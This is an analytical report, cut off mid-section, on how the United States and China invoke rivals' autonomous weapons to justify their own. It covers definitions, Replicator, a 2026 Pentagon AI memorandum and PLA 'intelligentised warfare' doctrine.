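# How states use rivals' autonomous weapons to justify their own

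## The argument and the terms it uses

Autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments that want such weapons, or the option of building them, may argue, for example, that the weapons are more accurate or cost less than crewed aircraft. They also argue that they have to build the weapons because a rival is building them, which this report calls the adversary argument.

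The United States supplies a plain instance. Senior American defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether their country is developing lethal autonomous weapons or already has them. They have stated that it "may be compelled to develop the systems" if its competitors choose to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing that the research staff of the US Congress write for legislators. The statement is mild and conditional, and it leaves out most of the reasoning it depends on. Written out, the argument runs:

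1. A rival has autonomous weapons, or will have them.
2. A state without them would be at a serious disadvantage against that rival.
3. Having them would remove the disadvantage.
4. No reliable agreement could limit both sides.
5. So the state must adopt them.

Only the first step and the conclusion appear in the officials' statement. The steps between can each fail separately.

The usual argument for step 2 is that jamming can cut the radio link a remotely piloted drone depends on, whereas a weapon that picks its own targets can keep working without one. The size of the disadvantage depends on how much jamming a state expects to meet. Step 3 is a stronger claim than it seems, because a state might reduce the disadvantage in some other way, such as by improving its defences against autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service lists whether the United States invests enough in "counter-autonomy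 capabilities" as an open question for legislators. The "must" in the conclusion holds only if matching the rival is better than such alternatives. Without step 4 the conclusion does not follow, since two states that could rely on a shared limit might both be safer under it than if both had autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed such limits for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

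### Four kinds of claim about the rival

Officials and commentators use at least four different claims as the factual premise in step 1, and evidence for one may not support another.

A present-threat claim is a claim that a rival already fields autonomous weapons. Ukrainian intelligence made one about the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and dives on a target) that Russia deployed in February 2025. Noah Tan writes in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the V2U can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. To establish such a claim, investigators need recovered hardware and software, or a strike for which they can show that no person chose the target.

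*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in about 2024, and that machines of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The description of how the Bakhmut drones worked comes from a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do, so his account is weaker evidence than an examination of a drone would be. The Bakhmut drones were also Ukrainian, so the episode would support a Russian present-threat claim about Ukraine better than it supports anyone's claim about Russia.

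The American officials' statement is a forecast claim, meaning that it says a rival will field autonomous weapons or may choose to. This is the weakest form of forecast, since the officials did not say that any competitor would build them. Budgets, test programmes, published plans and the same people's record on earlier forecasts all bear on a forecast. Inspecting the rival's present arsenal does not test it, so a government can keep repeating the claim for as long as the rival has not yet decided whether to field them.

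An offset claim is that autonomous weapons would make up for some other advantage a rival has, such as greater numbers. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters meant to bring together the American military's scattered drone efforts. He called the team setting it up Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which an outnumbered English army beat a larger French one with the longbow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, points out that France went on to win the war. This raises a fair worry about offsets in general, since the other side can acquire the new weapon too.

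Vincent (2026) reported on the day, in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, that Hegseth justified the command by citing the lessons of the war in Ukraine and the need to adapt quickly. Hegseth did not base his case on any rival's arsenal, so not every autonomous weapons programme is justified by pointing to an adversary.

To support an offset claim, a government has to count the rival's ships or soldiers and show that autonomous weapons would cancel the difference. It need not show that the rival has any autonomous weapons, so strictly speaking an offset claim replaces step 1 instead of supporting it. A treaty that removed autonomous weapons from both sides would not reduce the rival's ships or soldiers, so a state that reasons from an offset claim would have little to gain from it, even if it trusted the other side to comply.

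The fewer-limits claim is that the rival will use autonomous weapons with weaker legal or ethical restraints. Ross Coffman, a retired US lieutenant general, made this claim to Schogol, a reporter for the military news site Task & Purpose. Coffman said that the American military is not using AI to replace humans, but that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to do so. As an example, he described a weapon with an AI-equipped sensor that detects movement and fires automatically, and said, "That's what our adversaries are developing."

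Coffman's claim is about two sides, so it needs evidence about the rules and conduct of both. The American half is weaker than he made it sound. He may well be right about current American practice, but the Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials themselves often cite a rule that a human must be "in the loop", meaning that a person must select each target, but that no such rule exists. Coffman's words "aim" and "developing" also make his claim partly a forecast. The four kinds of claim are often mixed like this, and a listener who accepts one may come away believing another.

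### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Whether a rival "has" autonomous weapons depends on the definition, and states have not agreed on one. Two definitions come up most often.

The U.S. Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. A weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version read "human operator"; Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the missing word but considered the definition otherwise unchanged. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop but which can attack without that person's input (passage reprinted in DefenseScoop 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

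The other definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war. It covers weapons that, once someone has activated them, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention", which is nearly the Pentagon's wording. The ICRC goes further and explains that the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to hit, so the user does not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the strike will fall.

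The Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, shows how one weapon can be described as either autonomous or operator-controlled. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes the report's description of weapons that attacked without needing a data link to an operator, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the weapon was autonomous and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes from start to finish.

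Both accounts could be true of the same drone on different days. If an operator watches the video feed, picks out a lorry and orders the dive, the drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and falls outside the Red Cross definition. If the operator instead sends it to an area with instructions to find and hit military lorries, and the link then fails, it is autonomous under both definitions.

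The definitions seem to give different results in a case between those two. If the operator sends the drone against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft has just spotted, the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because the Pentagon gives a particular tank formation as an example of a specific target group. Under the Red Cross wording it looks autonomous, because the operator has not chosen which tank it will hit, or when. Tan points out in Just Security that the tanks may have scattered by the time a swarm arrives, and that the Pentagon has not made clear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

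A present-threat claim can be right about what a rival's weapons can do but wrong about how the rival uses them. The accusing state's own weapons can also be capable of more autonomy than it uses. The American company Anduril sells Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A foreign ministry that judged by technical capacity, as Ukrainian intelligence seems to have judged the V2U, could list the Altius as an American autonomous weapon. It could also list Israel's Harpy, which was finding and destroying radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s.

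The term "autonomous weapon" is so broad that people fill in its meaning from imagination. Bächle and Bareis (2025) argue in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that visions of these weapons prompt investment and competition, in addition to any effect of the weapons engineers have built. If they are right, a government may be responding to its picture of a rival's programme as much as to the programme itself.

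### Autonomous weapons and military AI

Military AI is any military use of artificial intelligence, and autonomous weapons are one part of it. Tan describes how AI automated or advised on steps before and after the firing of weapons during the war in Iran. Software that recommends a target to an officer is military AI, but it is not an autonomous weapon if the officer decides. Some weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, including many air-defence systems, run on simple fixed rules with no machine learning. A rival's heavy spending on AI is therefore poor evidence that it is building autonomous weapons, though states often treat it as such in their strategies.

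American orders of 2026 show how easily policy on military AI in general merges with policy on autonomous weapons. In January Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the firm, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on speeding up the use of AI across intelligence and warfare, which also ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The revision was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to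 ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision cut back testing or the scope for human judgement.

### The security dilemma

A government can fully accept the adversary argument, act on it, and end up no safer. Political scientists call this the security dilemma: one state takes steps to protect itself, another feels less safe and responds in kind, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. John Herz named it in 1950, and Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst where attack is easier than defence and where states cannot tell each other's defensive and offensive preparations apart. Autonomous weapons make a related distinction hard to draw. The difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may be a software setting and a standing order. Neither is visible from outside, so a cautious rival will plan for the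 worse case. Game theorists model the dilemma as a choice by two players between arming and holding back. The concept assumes that neither side wants to attack, so it does not apply when Ukraine builds autonomous drones to use against Russian troops. Russia has already invaded, and Ukraine could not bring peace by showing restraint to reassure it.

### Doctrine as evidence

Doctrine here means official statements of how a state will equip its forces and how they will fight. It includes strategies, directives and white papers, as well as a minister's speech announcing a new command, though a speech is not binding in the way a directive is. Coffman's interview does not count because he had retired and spoke for himself.

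Governments write public doctrine for several audiences, including the legislators who approve funding and the rivals they hope to deter. This gives governments reasons to exaggerate what others are doing and to stay vague about their own plans. Tan writes in Just Security that, on the natural reading of Directive 3000.09, the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any offensive fully autonomous weapon, and no report contradicts this. Yet the Pentagon has never directly said so. Congress is entitled to know more than the public, because the law requires the defence secretary to report to its defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Public doctrine is good evidence of how a government wants to justify its choices, but much weaker evidence of what it owns or privately fears.

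Leaks of internal doctrine occasionally make it possible to compare what states say in public with what they tell their own forces. Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), relying on internal documents seen by Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. Sputnik's retelling of the Bloomberg story, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), includes a line to the effect that the speed of future war and adversaries' success with AI may require the US military to start using fully autonomous systems. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making the Pentagon look reckless, and its Chinese text is at least two steps removed from the original, so the wording deserves little trust. If the line is genuine, American planners have made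 the adversary argument more bluntly to their own forces than officials have to the public.

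## How the United States makes the case

Most of the American argument is public, and it began after the American rules were issued. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and about two years later its leaders began to say publicly that rivals' progress called for a new push into AI and autonomy. The directive contains no argument about rivals. It mentions adversaries as a condition for testing, requiring that a weapon work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", in the 2023 wording that the Congressional Research Service quotes.

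The directive still bears on the adversary argument because it does not ban autonomous weapons. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person only has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, without a person picking each target. Weapons that the directive covers also need approval from three senior officials before development and from three again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this review in an urgent military need. Officials warn that a rival may force the United States to build such weapons, but the directive already allows it to do so with these approvals or a waiver.

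American officials have also defended autonomy without mentioning rivals. In a March 2018 white paper, the government argued that automated targeting can help weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That argument, if sound, would hold even if no other country had autonomous weapons.

### The Third Offset

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, announced a drive for new military technology that the Pentagon came to call the Third Offset. His deputy, Robert Work, became its main advocate. He explained at length why the country needed it in a speech to a Washington think tank, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015).

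An offset strategy, as Work described it, answers an opponent's strength with a strength of a different kind. In the 1950s the United States countered larger Soviet forces along the inner German border with battlefield nuclear weapons. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons to make that threat hard to believe, so American planners turned to precision-guided conventional weapons. Work thought this second advantage was running out because at least two large states were spending heavily to match American guided munitions. The third was to come from AI and autonomy. In Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he said the strategy "basically hypothesizes" that advances in both will lead to "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming".

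The core of the American case is that autonomy would offset rivals' strength in missiles. Robert Work, as deputy defense secretary, also argued that rivals were pursuing autonomy themselves. He said that American intelligence suggested adversaries "are already contemplating this move" and that China was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy. He also quoted Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff, who had said it was possible that Russia would soon create a fully robotic unit able to operate independently. These are thin grounds for a forecast, but Work's conclusion was much firmer. He quoted with approval the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon: "We're already in this competition whether we like it or not."

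The speech also contains an early claim that rivals will accept fewer limits on autonomous weapons. Work suggested that authoritarian governments see their own people as the weak link and so "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". He called this a hypothesis, and his evidence was a Soviet plan for a fully automated system to find and strike targets. The inference is doubtful, since a government that distrusts its officers might instead insist on approving each strike from the capital.

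Work said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, except that a machine should be free to respond when an attack comes too fast for people. This position is stricter than the directive. It also fits poorly with his own list of technologies, where he introduced one item as "semi-autonomous weapons" but called it "autonomous weapons" when he summed up.

Work told his audience that he planned around "potential adversary capabilities, not necessarily intentions". Rivals who follow this common rule of military planning will respond to American autonomous weapons whatever the Americans mean to do with them, which feeds the security dilemma. Work also said that "we shouldn't count on a lasting advantage", because commercial firms were driving AI and anyone could buy the results, whereas in the 1970s the Pentagon knew that the Soviet Union could not keep up in electronics. If he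 is right, step 3 of the adversary argument, that having the weapons would remove the disadvantage, is true only for a while, and the United States would have to keep renewing its gains.

The Congressional Research Service (2016) counted lethal autonomous weapons among the elements of the Third Offset and wrote that their development "is perceived as occurring or likely to occur" among many potential adversaries. That phrase combines a claim about a present threat with a forecast, and it does not identify who holds the perception.

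### "Compelled"

The Pentagon completed its first AI strategy in 2018 and published a summary in February 2019. In the summary, it named China and Russia as the leading examples of states investing in military AI, partly in applications that raised questions about international norms and human rights. It warned that this spending threatened to erode American advantages. The argument combines a forecast about the military balance with a claim that rivals accept fewer limits. It concerns military AI in general and does not establish whether either country was building an autonomous weapon.

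The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence went further in March 2021. Congress had set up the panel, which was led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, with Work as his deputy. The commissioners argued that defending without AI against adversaries who had it would invite disaster, because people cannot keep pace with machines. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they did not expect Russia or China to honour one. They also saw little evidence that rivals reviewed such weapons as rigorously as the Pentagon did. Their report comes closer than any other American document to setting out the whole adversary argument, including step 4, that no reliable agreement could limit both sides. Step 4 is a forecast claim too, because it rests on their prediction of how Russia and China would behave.

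In a one-sentence summary of the official position, the Congressional Research Service (2019) wrote that some senior leaders had said the United States "may be compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if "potential U.S. adversaries" did so. It kept that wording in December 2020, but by September 2022 it had replaced the adversaries with "U.S. competitors", a wider class, since a competitor need not be an enemy. It has used "competitors" ever since. Its description of America's own arsenal also changed, first in Congressional Research Service (2024) and again in March 2026.

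| Edition | Does the United States have such weapons? | Whose choice might compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | It "does not currently have" them | "potential U.S. adversaries" |
| December 2020 | It "does not currently have" them | "potential U.S. adversaries" |
| September 2022 | It "does not currently have" them | "U.S. competitors" |
| February 2024 | It "is not known to currently have" them | "U.S. competitors" |
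| March 2026 | Officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether it is developing or has developed them | "U.S. competitors" |

The second column matters more than the third. In 2020 the sentence described a United States that had no such weapons, was not developing any, and would start only if others did. No weapon had yet gone through the directive's senior review. By 2026 officials would not say whether development had begun. The United States may already have the weapons, so it is not clearly waiting for anyone to compel it. The conditional has survived, but a rival can no longer infer from it that the United States is holding back and would keep doing so if the rival did too.

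The questions that the Congressional Research Service suggests to legislators have moved in the same direction. In 2020 and 2022 it proposed asking to what extent potential adversaries were developing these weapons. In 2026 it proposed asking about "the status" of competitors' development, which assumes there is some, and whether the United States should slow or accelerate its own. All of this wording is the service's own, and it names none of the officials it summarises. The edits therefore show how well-informed staff understood the official position, but are weaker evidence that any particular official changed their mind.

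### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field large numbers of uncrewed systems cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them (the Pentagon's word is "attritable"). She justified it as a way to help overcome China's biggest advantage, mass, which she described as "more ships, more missiles, more people", according to Defence Connect's *US officials detail 'Replicator' plan for attritable autonomous systems*. She set a target of fielding "multiple thousands" of systems in several domains, such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months, or by the end of August 2025 at the latest. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) reports that she repeated the target in a second speech nine days later.

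Replicator is the clearest American example of the offset claim. Hicks's argument for it would hold even if China had no autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains how small systems were supposed to make up for an enemy's large fleets. Combat power spread over many inexpensive machines is harder to find and destroy, and an enemy who fires a costly interceptor at a cheap drone spends more than the drone cost.

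In *Move Fast and Scale*, a later account of how the programme came about, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, write that their main concern was the Pentagon's slowness in buying new equipment, which China's military growth had made urgent. In June 2023 an adviser, Joy Shanaberger, recommended putting the department's leaders behind one big bet that would also force wider reform, an idea she first presented as a "Trojan Horse". They chose the equipment only afterwards. Hicks quickly thought of uncrewed systems because she had long believed the armed services were neglecting them, and because US Indo-Pacific Command had recently put them at the top of its list of requests.

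Pointing to China also gave the Pentagon's leaders leverage over their own services, their suppliers and Congress. This does not mean that Hicks exaggerated the Chinese threat, and the Pacific commanders' request suggests that the military need was real. Hicks and Sherman write that they worked with intelligence experts on public wording that would suit American messages to both the Chinese military and allies, so the speech is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted Beijing to hear.

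The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on Replicator over two years. Its purchases included the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, and Anduril's Altius-600 drone, and the first systems reached troops around May 2024. In January 2025, as she left office, Hicks said the programme was on track. When the deadline came in August 2025, Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reported more modest results than the headline suggested. The former director, T.S. Allen, said his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract by the time he left a few months earlier.

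Several current and former officials gave DefenseScoop (2025) about the same figure, which it noted was short of the goal. The Washington Times (2025) also found that only hundreds seemed to have reached the forces, though the exact number is classified. By then the Pentagon had moved the programme to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. Hicks and Sherman say they cannot tell whether industry met the target on time, and that it may have done so since.

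Replicator probably missed its deadline by a wide margin, with most of the missing drones ordered but not yet built. The shortfall matters more for an offset claim than for the other kinds of claim, because the offset depended on having large numbers of drones. A few hundred drones do not make up for a larger navy, but the shortfall does not show that several thousand could not. Funding has also continued. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the budget law of July 2025 put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding the same kinds of equipment.

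Replicator is also weak evidence that the United States has fielded autonomous weapons. The programme uses "autonomous" for machines that carry sensors or supplies as well as for machines that attack, and Anduril's chief executive says that even with the Altius, an operator makes the final decision to strike.

### The memorandum of January 2026

The Trump administration kept Replicator's equipment but changed the argument for it. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War. In the memorandum to senior leaders, he wrote that the military must "build on its lead over our adversaries" in adopting AI (Department of War, 2026).

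A claim to be ahead does not fit any of the four kinds of claim about a rival. Work had argued that rivals were catching up, and Hicks that China had more of nearly everything. Hegseth says the United States is winning and concludes that it must go faster. Hardly any evidence could count against this argument, because it implies that the country should extend a large lead and hurry if the lead is shrinking. A government that reasons this way would have no cause to slow down even if its rival did.

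The phrase "AI arms race" appears once in the memorandum, in a paragraph telling programme managers to buy software with interchangeable parts. Hegseth assumes the race exists without arguing for it. He said more in the speech that launched the strategy, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, where he complained that the Pentagon had been holding a "peacetime science fair" and that its potential adversaries were in a "wartime arms race". He also promised to "extend our lead in military AI". Both can be true if the United States is ahead but losing ground, though judging that would require figures for each side.

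In the most quoted sentence, Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. A badly aligned military system might attack the wrong targets or go beyond its orders. If he meant the term in this sense, he was telling the department to field AI that it does not fully trust, because he thought waiting was more dangerous.

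The remark may have a milder meaning. In the speech, he made it just after complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", so "alignment" there could mean agreement among offices. The surrounding sentences in the memorandum, on learning speed and adoption rates, do not make clear which meaning is intended.

On either reading, the comparison needs two quantities, and the memorandum gives neither. The harm from moving slowly depends on how close the rivals are, and Hegseth had just written that they are behind. A bigger American lead leaves more time to fix a system that does not do what its makers want, so a reader who believes his first claim has less reason to accept this one. He could argue that the lead is fragile or that rivals are gaining quickly, but the public text contains no such argument.

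Hegseth's memorandum could hardly cite a rival's autonomous weapons to justify American ones, because it names no rival. It refers to "our adversaries", "AI-enabled adversaries" and "the enemy", and never to China or Russia. Hegseth names no type of weapon either. The closest he comes is describing two projects. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology firms to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it, and Agent Network is to build AI agents for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The memorandum refers to a classified annex, which may well name both rivals and weapons, but outsiders cannot check an argument about unnamed adversaries.

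Hegseth's memorandum lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, and sets up a Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement not in statute. It does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive is department policy rather than statute, so the board could apparently waive its testing rules. Since December 2025, Congress has required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver under the directive, so legislators should at least find out.

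Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use", a demand that Anthropic resisted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's technology immediately, and Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. The government thus treated an American supplier's refusal as itself a threat to national security.

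Hegseth did not name a rival in September either, when he cited the war in Ukraine to justify the Autonomous Warfare Command. The only hint of a larger rival was the name Project Agincourt.

### The case at its strongest

American officials' statements can be combined into a better argument than the memorandum's. It begins with Taiwan, which China claims and has not renounced taking by force. Work described the aim of American strategy as "deterrence by denial", which means persuading an opponent that an attack would fail rather than threatening to punish it afterwards. An invasion force would have to cross well over a hundred kilometres of sea in ships. American reinforcements would have to travel thousands of kilometres and then break into a region where, according to Work, the opponent can fire missiles as densely and accurately as American forces can.

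Large numbers of cheap drones already in the area could attack the invasion fleet without the United States having to match China ship for ship. Hicks said that they could "help a determined defender stop a larger aggressor". She did not name Taiwan in that passage but almost certainly meant it. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, was more explicit, telling *The Washington Post* in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to buy time for other forces to arrive.

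Autonomy has a clear role in this plan because Chinese jamming would cut many of the radio links between drones and operators, and a force that needed one pilot for each drone would run out of pilots. The case would hold even if every American estimate of China's autonomous weapons were wrong, because it is based on the size of China's fleet and the width of the Taiwan Strait.

Speed is the second part of the argument, and it is strongest in defence. Work's example was Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. Its computer works out which incoming rockets will land on empty ground and leaves those alone. Work pointed out that the time available for such decisions is shrinking. When a missile will arrive in seconds, waiting for a person to approve each shot may let it through. Few people object to machines that shoot at missiles, though, and many armed forces have had them for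 decades. The argument is weaker for a swarm searching for vehicles, where an operator may have minutes to decide and the target may turn out to be a bus. American officials usually do not mention this difference when they speak of "machine speed".

Officials also warn of the danger of falling behind. Work quoted a bank's report on robotics, which warned that companies slow to invest would "see their competitiveness slip", and said that this applied directly to military competition. The analogy understates the military risk, since a company that adopts a technology late can usually copy its competitors, but an army may lose a war before it catches up. His comparison with the years between the world wars is better. Every major army had access to tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany was the first to combine them into a new way of fighting.

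Replicator's record partly supports this. The programme had the deputy secretary's personal attention and still took two years to deliver hundreds of drones, so a state that waited for proof of a rival's lead would wait much longer for its own response. But the record is a better reason to start experiments and training early than to skip tests, and Work himself expected the first money to go to war games, experiments and demonstrations.

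The Congressional Research Service lists as an open question whether the Replicator systems have the range for a war in the Pacific and can withstand the weather there. If they cannot reach the Taiwan Strait, or have to launch from bases that Chinese missiles can hit, their numbers matter much less.

The other doubt is whether Beijing believes the threat, since deterrence by denial works only on an opponent who expects to fail. Hicks and Sherman report that public commentary in China dismissed Replicator as "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy". Such commentary is a poor guide to what Chinese commanders think. But Work's formula was "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage". With Replicator, the Pentagon announced the goal and classified the number of systems, which gave a sceptical commander little reason to reconsider.

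## How China makes the case

Chinese officials argue that AI is changing the form of war and that China has to change with it. They mention the United States mainly as the country that is furthest ahead, and seldom argue that China needs autonomous weapons because the United States has them. Since 2018, Chinese diplomats have also offered to ban some autonomous weapons.

### Intelligentised warfare

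Theorists in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide modern military history into stages. In mechanised warfare, armies won by destroying things with tanks, ships and aircraft. In informatised warfare, for which China's 2015 military strategy told the PLA to prepare, the side that gathers and uses information best has the advantage. The PLA calls the next stage intelligentised warfare, which Li Shijiang and two other PLA authors define as a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". Iida, a researcher at the Japanese defence ministry's think tank, quotes this definition in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), a survey of the Chinese debate.

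Li Shijiang and his co-authors treat it as a law of history that new technology changes how wars are fought. In their account, gunpowder made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete, the steam engine led to mechanised war, and AI will bring the next change. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University ties each stage to the way people produce goods, a recognisably Marxist idea, and reasons that a country whose economy runs on AI will also fight with it.

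On the view that production methods decide how wars are fought, an army has to adopt the new weapons whatever its rivals do. This replaces step 1 of the adversary argument, that a rival has the weapons, with a claim about technology. It also makes step 4, that no agreement could limit both sides, almost irrelevant, because officers who hold this view would not expect a treaty to hold back the change, even if it restrained a rival.

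Intelligentised warfare covers much more than autonomous weapons. PLA writers also expect AI to help commanders make decisions and to wear down the enemy's will to fight. Autonomous weapons are part of the concept because many of these writers expect unmanned systems to do most of the fighting at the front while people direct the campaign from the rear.

The Chinese idea of AI weapons predates the Third Offset, the American drive for autonomy that began in 2014. Kania (2020) reports in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that the PLA's official dictionary had an entry for "AI weapon" in 2011, describing one that can "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". The entry does not show that China had a weapons programme at the time, and Kania also finds that PLA strategists study American strategy closely. But the entry counts against any suggestion that China took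 up the idea only in response to the Third Offset.

### What the leadership has said

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set national goals for AI up to 2030 in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. It gave mostly economic and social reasons, including slower growth and an ageing population. On international competition, it wrote that "the world's major developed countries" were treating AI as a way to become more competitive and protect their security, but it didn't name any of them. It admitted that China was behind in basic theory, high-end chips and much else, and concluded that the country must "firmly seize the major historic opportunity" and build a "first-mover advantage".

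The plan devotes one paragraph to the armed forces. It calls for AI to support command, war-gaming and defence equipment, and for civilian and military researchers to share their results. It does not mention weapons that choose their own targets.

Xi Jinping, China's leader, has expressed the same hope for the military. Kania quotes him urging the armed forces to overtake "as latecomers, turning sharply to surpass", which seems to refer to passing another car on a bend. A change in technology gives an army that is behind a chance to skip a stage on which the leading army has already spent heavily. In October 2017 Xi told the Communist Party's 19th congress to speed up "military intelligentization", which Kania treats as authoritative guidance to the PLA.

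This argument from opportunity differs from the adversary argument. If the United States gave up autonomous weapons, a state that wanted them only to match the Americans would lose its reason to build them, while one that hoped to overtake the Americans would see a better chance to do so.

The official Chinese text closest to the adversary argument is *China's National Defense in the New Era*, which the State Council Information Office published in July 2019, five months after the Pentagon named China and Russia in the summary of its AI strategy. It accuses the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through new technology and organisation. It also says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", that China faces a "growing technological generation gap", and that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries".

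Even the white paper does not explicitly link its accusation against the United States to autonomous weapons. The accusation concerns American military strength in general, and the sentence about "intelligent" and "unmanned" weapons describes a worldwide trend without naming a country. The office did not claim that the United States or any other particular rival had autonomous weapons or would soon have them. It complained that China was behind. This complaint could also justify military spending at home and reassure neighbours abroad, so it is weaker evidence of what Chinese commanders believed.

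Xi went further at the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, when he called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces". Of the leadership's public instructions, this is the closest to a call for autonomous weapons, though remote-controlled drones could also satisfy it. The navy's official newspaper ran a series to help its personnel understand what he meant, and the China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College has translated articles from it (CMSI 2024).

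The same State Council office published the newest white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, in November 2025. It wrote that "a certain country" was seeking "absolute strategic superiority" and had moved medium-range missiles into the Asia-Pacific. The details fit only the United States, and UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, also identifies it as the country.

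The office justifies nuclear weapons and military AI differently in this paper. It explicitly cites adversaries to justify China's nuclear weapons, saying the country "was compelled" to develop them to deal with nuclear threats and break a monopoly. American officials use the same verb about autonomous weapons. The office does not say China was compelled to develop military AI. It says China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and is modernising in line with "global military revolution trends", its security requirements and the practical needs of defence.

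Six weeks later Hegseth wrote of an "AI arms race" as an established fact. The Chinese denial may be narrower than it sounds. On nuclear weapons, the office explains that not racing means not competing in spending, numbers or scale. If the same is true of AI, China could develop any type of weapon and still say it was not racing, provided it did not try to match the Americans in quantity.

China's legislature adopted the current five-year plan in March 2026. Tang writes in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that it is the first five-year plan under Xi to mention unmanned and intelligent warfare. The planners also want "green channels" to bring civilian technology into the armed forces faster. In EUCLERA's English translation, the chapter on civilian technology does not mention any foreign power, and its stated aim is to advance defence and the economy together. Tang interprets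 the repetition of old goals as a sign that earlier reforms disappointed the leadership. If so, part of the urgency comes from slow progress at home, much as Hicks's impatience with Pentagon purchasing helped motivate Replicator.

### What officers write

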